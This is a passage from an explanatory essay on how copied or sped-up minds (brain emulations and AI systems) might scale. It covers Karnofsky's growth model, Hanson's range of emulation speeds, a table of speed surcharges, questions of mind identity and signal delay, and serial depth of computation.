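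In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year. Every ten units are enough to make one more copy, and the year's ideas raise productivity by 5%. Growth starts slowly, but the numbers eventually become too large for the spreadsheet. When the population grows at a constant rate instead, the spreadsheet can model about 1,000 years without the numbers getting too large. Karnofsky thinks a real economy with copying could double every year or even every month, until it ran short of something like energy or space.

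The argument is strongest for work that can be split among copies. Copies of a president could meet every voter who asked for an interview, and copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could enter all the fields she never had time for. The argument is weaker for research. Karnofsky acknowledges that growth accelerates only if the population grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Also, if each discovery builds on the last, twice as many researchers will make fewer than twice as many discoveries a year. Economists would need to measure how much research output rises when the number of people working at the same time doubles. Copies are enough if output nearly doubles, but if it hardly changes, the economy would need faster minds to keep accelerating.

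### Hanson's range of speeds

Hanson also expects a great many copies, but at very different speeds. *The Age of Em* calls an emulation at a thousand times human speed a "kilo-em" and one at a thousandth a "milli-em". Hanson assumes that cost is roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, so a subjective hour of thought costs about the same at any speed in that range. The choice of speed then depends on the work. An emulation that controls a small robot needs quick reactions, and one that talks to humans should run at about their speed. Emulations that often talk to each other benefit from matching speeds, so Hanson expects most of them to run near a common speed, within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed.

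Faster minds would do jobs where speed matters, such as negotiating, racing a competitor or finishing a project before the economy changes. Hanson particularly emphasizes coordination. Two emulations can do two related tasks and meet regularly, or one emulation at twice the speed can do both without meetings. The single emulation loses some time switching between tasks and may be less skilled at one of them, but Hanson thinks this is worth it when the tasks are closely connected. He imagines one very fast emulation writing an entire software project or filling the top thousand management jobs in a firm.

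This is the same trade-off as in the 1,000-hour project, except that Hanson's fast mind has no surcharge until it reaches extreme speeds. On today's hardware the surcharge starts much earlier, because exchanging spikes limits an emulated brain to tens or hundreds of times real time.

### Few fast minds or many slower ones

The commenter who proposed cutting a brain into cubes expected a data centre to run only a few minds, each very fast. The best case for this view is that a fast mind can do anything its slower copies could do together, and can also work through steps that the copies can't divide among themselves because each depends on the one before. If a data centre has 100,000 processors and a brain has billions of neurons, adding processors should speed up a mind almost proportionally over a wide range, so the owner would have no reason to accept slower copies. The commenter added that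 this doesn't require processors with a higher clock speed.

The critic replied that the cost of running a mind rises faster than its speed. Processors become less efficient as their clock speed rises, and splitting one mind across more processors requires more communication between them. A few jobs would justify the expense, just as some trading firms pay for a chain of microwave towers to save a few milliseconds. Most computing doesn't need to be that fast, so most minds would run on slower, more efficient hardware. If preparing a mind has a large fixed cost, the owner can also pay it once and make many copies.

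The surcharge for speed would decide between them. It is the factor by which the hardware or the price increases, divided by the factor by which the speed increases. Earlier measurements and estimates give some values:

| Case | Speed multiplied by | Hardware or price multiplied by | Cost per hour of thinking multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim, whole brain, 4,608 to 18,432 nodes | 3.8 | 4 | 1.06 |
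| CerebroSim, half brain, 9,216 to 18,432 nodes | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Square millimetre of cortex, 1 to 2 nodes | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Language model with 405 billion weights, 8 to 128 chips | 9 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Fast mode of some coding services | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |

The first row supports the commenter, since a surcharge of 6% is smaller than what almost any team loses to coordination. The other rows support the critic, at least for work that divides easily. The two are describing different parts of the same curve, on which the surcharge for speed is small while every node has plenty to calculate and large once the nodes spend much of their time waiting. The last row is a price and may include extra profit, but it fits the critic's prediction that most users will take the ordinary speed and a few will pay for more.

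No emulation at human speed exists, so none of the rows starts from one. Settling the question for emulations would require measuring the surcharge at one, ten and a hundred times real time.

### One larger mind or several

The commenter's side also replied that by the time extra processors stopped making a mind faster, the emulations would have had years of subjective time to learn how to enlarge their brains. They would then use new processors to add neurons, so a data centre would still hold only a few minds, each smarter than before.

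The critic had already objected that a part of a brain that communicates little with the rest is easy to run in parallel, but the result is then "multiple brains". The commenter's side replied that these might all belong to a single emulation. In that case, the number of minds is a question about personal identity and can't be determined from the layout of the computer.

Parts that communicate sparsely can still form one mind. A brain has relatively few connections between its areas, yet people regard it as one mind. Whether the parts share memories and goals seems more important, as does whether what one part learns can quickly influence what any other part does. OpenAI's agents were several minds by this standard, because each had its own record and used messages to learn what the others had found. Cannell's 300 clones with a single working memory would be harder to classify.

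Someone choosing hardware doesn't need to decide whether the parts form one mind or several, because the running time depends only on how often the parts need one another's results. The answer might matter a great deal to the parts, however, if the owner wanted to switch one of them off.

It is also uncertain whether a larger brain would think better. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a much smaller brain, probably came from better "software". On this view, brains grew because improved wiring made extra neurons more useful. Adding neurons to an emulation without knowing how to connect them might improve it very little.

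### Longer paths in a larger mind

A larger mind needs a larger machine, and signals take longer to cross it. A machine with a thousand times the volume is ten times as wide. If its cables lengthen from 100 metres to 1 kilometre, the top speed that keeps the transmission delay within 1 millisecond of simulated time falls from 1,500 to 150 times real time. If the machine spreads over a single floor instead, a thousand times the area makes it about 32 times as wide, and the top speed falls to 47 times real time.

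The designer could avoid this by lengthening the delays in proportion to the distances. The machine could then keep its speed, but a signal from one end of the mind to the other would take longer in the mind's own time. Thoughts that needed distant parts to work together would be slower, while thoughts within one region would be as quick as before. Large language models slow down as they grow for a related reason.

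### Serial depth

The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. By Hanson's figure, a neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, so a brain can do at most about 50 such steps per second. A chain of 1,000 steps would take at least 20 seconds, so brains could not have evolved to use one for anything as urgent as recognising a predator. A one-gigahertz processor can do 1,000 simple operations in sequence in about a microsecond.

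Running an emulation 100 times faster does not deepen its thoughts. It gets through 100 times as many steps in a calendar day, but each second of its own time still contains about 50. An artificial mind could use far longer chains of steps within one moment of thought. At the estimated 470 tokens per second for a single conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already runs through almost 19,000 layers per second in sequence, although a layer is not equivalent to a neuron's reaction.

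Some problems may require depth, meaning a long sequence of steps that each depend on the last. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that parts of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently serial, so extra processors cannot shorten them efficiently. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* gives the example of linear programming, a common method of planning under constraints. Computer scientists suspect that no parallel method can dramatically speed up its exact solution, but fast approximations are usually good enough. Depth is therefore most valuable where a nearly correct answer is useless, as in a proof.

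Depth can also save memory. A program that must return the sine of a number within two clock cycles has to look it up in a large stored table. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer and needs almost no table. The brain may rely on similar shortcuts, storing a great deal because it has no time to calculate. An artificial mind with a fast serial processor might then need less memory than a brain, at least for some tasks. The saving would be smaller if the calculation had to keep fetching data from distant memory. An emulation couldn't make this trade, because it has to store the person's synapses.
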